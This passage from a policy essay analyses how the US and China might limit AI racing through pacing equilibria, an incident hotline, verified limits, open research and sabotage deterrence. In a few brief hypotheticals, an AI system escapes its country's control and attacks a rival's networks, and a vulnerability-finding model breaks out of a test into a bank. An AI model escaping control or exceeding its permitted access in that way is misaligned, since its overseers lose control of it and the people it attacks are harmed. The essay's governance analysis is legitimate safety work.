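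If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, they can sustain pacing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth each would get if both raced. But racing is also an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the growth a firm would give up by slowing down alone. If α is 1, β is 0.9 and g is 0.5, these limits are 5% and 50% a year. When λ is between these limits, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

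Now suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, L years after building it. A firm can then race for L years before its rival notices and starts racing too. Measured in years of current profit, breaking away is worth

B(L) = (e^(kL) − 1)/k + e^(kL)/(r − α + β + λ), where k = α − βg − r − λ

The first term covers the time before the rival's response reaches the market, and the second covers the time after. Pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)], or 6.7 if r is 0.2. With a 10% yearly risk of disaster, breaking away is worth 5.0 if the rival notices at once, 6.2 if it takes six months and 7.6 if it takes a year. Pacing is therefore the better choice for lags of up to about eight months. If the risk is 20%, it is the better choice for lags of up to almost two years, because the higher risk makes racing less attractive.

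I chose these numbers only to illustrate the formula, so nothing depends on the exact figure of eight months.

If every yearly rate in the example doubled, for instance because AI had sped up research, the longest tolerable lag would halve to about four months, which is shorter than the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With any lag in disclosure, racing remains an equilibrium, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so.

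Two differences explain most of the disagreement between these models. First, teams in the earlier models choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Second, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams learn who is ahead, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level and learn whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. (In Ding's model, B learns something about A's position and can respond only by accelerating or not.) An agreement should therefore probably reveal violations quickly and reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

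Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the main drawback of disclosure, which is that it can help rivals catch up. They assume that firms can't copy anything from each other. They also assume that a hidden AI model can't cause a disaster before its release, which understates the danger of systems that developers use in-house.

### A hotline without verification

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to an arrangement that requires them to reveal almost no secrets. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their trade-consultation mechanism that month. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House, both announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

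*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of their dialogue, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI, and promised that the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the AI dialogue and promised that the exchange would take place in November.

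Neither the term "incident" nor the duty to report one is clear. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a side fails to report.

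It is unclear whether those talks took place. On November 24, Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as scheduled for that month. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary says they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side can easily check whether the other complies, because an outsider who sees a strike can't tell whether a person approved it.

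Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and channel have no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI development. She therefore evaluates them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. If an AI system escaped one country's control and attacked a rival's networks, a quick message might stop the rival from treating the attack as deliberate.

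The two sides could also use the dialogue to share useful knowledge without revealing much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

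The channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and explaining an incident may expose the secret. If A's flaw-finder broke out of a test and into a bank in B's country, A couldn't explain the break-in honestly without revealing that the flaw-finder exists. A might still explain, because B would already have noticed the break-in and might suspect something worse. The channel is therefore most likely to work after an accident has partly exposed the secret, which is too late to warn B about what A is building. A also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one.

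Even this modest arrangement was hard to start. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Washington initially issued no matching statement. The paper warns that worries about access, verification and relative advantage could disrupt the talks.

### Verified limits

Verified limits require A to reveal more secrets, but they give B some evidence that A is keeping its word. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the US and China might verify limits on AI. They propose turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and recommend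 research on methods that both countries could trust.

They are cautious about how soon any of this could work. Some of the mechanisms are more developed than others, and finding acceptable ones will take more testing and more discussions with governments and companies. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it is some evidence that researchers in both countries can discuss verification in detail without suspecting a trick.

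The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research until development could continue safely. People would keep access to current AI applications.

Both governments would receive all the monitoring data, so A's secrets would go directly to the rival it fears most. Counting chips reveals little about methods, but enforcing a ban on dangerous research requires inspectors to know what researchers are working on. An inspector may learn a better training method just by checking whether it is allowed.

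A halt would make some of these secrets less valuable. If nobody may train a stronger model, a rival that complies has little use for a better training method. But a rival that cheats could use the method to get more from a small group of hidden chips, so the protection a halt offers depends on how well hidden chips can be detected under the treaty. A halt also wouldn't reduce the value of A's existing flaw-finder, which A could keep using.

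Governments may agree to limit only what they can verify most easily. An article in War on the Rocks compares AI limits to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests. It describes monitoring computing resources as the most straightforward option, since outsiders can see data centres and their power supplies. A similar first agreement on AI might cover very large training runs and leave out small specialised systems.

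In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, even such a partial agreement could be useful. B would learn about a forbidden run while it was under way or soon afterwards, months before A released the resulting model, and could respond without knowing how good the model was.

### Publishing the research and guarding the weights

AI 2040, a 2026 plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Under the deal, frontier developers would make nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments public. They would keep model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information inside secure data centres.

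The plan separates data centres that develop models from those that only serve customers. American and Chinese auditors would monitor the development centres, and anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments on the latest models. Outgoing information would pass through a public channel limited to about one megabyte a second. Sending out a one-terabyte model at that speed would take about 12 days, so the limit alone wouldn't protect the weights. A thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data, because everyone can read the channel.

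The main argument for this much openness is that outside experts could criticise developers' safety claims, and governments would depend less on advice from the companies they regulate. Openness would also weaken the incentive to race, because a developer gains little from a risky new method if its competitors can use it immediately. It would largely eliminate advantages that depend on rivals not copying a method, whereas the other arrangements try to work around those advantages.

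However, publishing better methods also helps anyone with a secret project. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback partly because it doubts that secrecy would work well. It guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan. About 47% would leak if researchers worked inside a guarded site and only approved reports came out, and 14% if people could not leave the site at all. The plan's main safeguard is to limit how many dangerous new methods anyone develops.

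The group acknowledges that its members aren't security experts, so these figures are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, ordinary secrecy protects less than its supporters assume, and the choice is partly about whether the public learns what spies would learn anyway. The argument is weaker for A's flaw-finder, because publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers before defenders could respond. That list would presumably have to be among the few things kept secret.

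### Spying and sabotage without an agreement

States could also refuse to disclose anything and rely on their spies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

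The threat of sabotage requires no inspectors or signed agreement, which makes it attractive to states that would never agree on verification. It could also support an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh cite *Superintelligence Strategy* and AI 2040 as accounts of how this threat might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

Deterrence of this kind works only if each state can see in time what the other is doing. AI Frontiers has argued that both are likely to fail at this. A state that misses a rival's project won't deter it, and one that mistakes ordinary work for a bid for dominance may attack without cause. Supporters can reply that a state can deter a rival without being certain to detect its project, because even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth billions of dollars is a serious threat.

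That reply is reasonable for very large projects, but A could run a small specialised system almost anywhere. The threat of sabotage may also depend on secrecy. A's flaw-finder would be well suited to sabotaging B's training runs, but if A proved that it had one, B could repair its systems. A would therefore have to make a vague threat that B might not believe. Relying on sabotage also gives both states a new reason to hide the capabilities that a disclosure agreement would cover.

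A state can also slow a rival without an agreement, by restricting what the rival can buy. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. Such controls give China a reason to hide how many chips it has and where they came from, and an agreement with verified limits would need that information first.

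### Who would sign

The table gives a rough judgement of how three kinds of party would see each arrangement. These judgements are inferred from the models and from how governments have behaved.

| | A clear leader | A close second | Two parties unsure who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Would accept | Would accept | Would accept |
| Verified limits | Only if it fears a disaster, or the limits preserve its lead | If the limits let it catch up | The most likely to accept |
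| Open research | Unlikely, unless its lead rests on chips | Likely, since it has a lot to learn | Possibly, if each expects a fair exchange |
| Spying and sabotage | If it can protect its data centres | If it can threaten the leader's | Risky for both |

Much depends on how a limit affects the leader's position. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, so it eventually loses its lead. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. A complete halt would keep the leader ahead, which should suit it better but give the follower a reason to refuse. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to dislike the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

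In 2026, the United States seemed to think it was ahead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

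According to a 2026 report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Foreign Minister Wang Yi has called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". This fits China's interests as a close second in AI, but it isn't strong evidence that China would accept inspections. A government can support global rules for diplomatic reasons and still object to opening its data centres. The United States did much the same when it proposed inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

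Two parties that don't know who leads have the best chance of agreeing on verified limits, because each can expect to gain about as much information as it gives up. They also have the most to fear from a detailed comparison. If it showed that they were nearly level, they might neglect safety, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and if it showed a large gap, the leader might no longer want the agreement. They would therefore do better to agree on the limits and penalties first and begin with checks on large training runs, because starting with a full exchange of capability reports could remove the uncertainty that had made both sides willing to sign.
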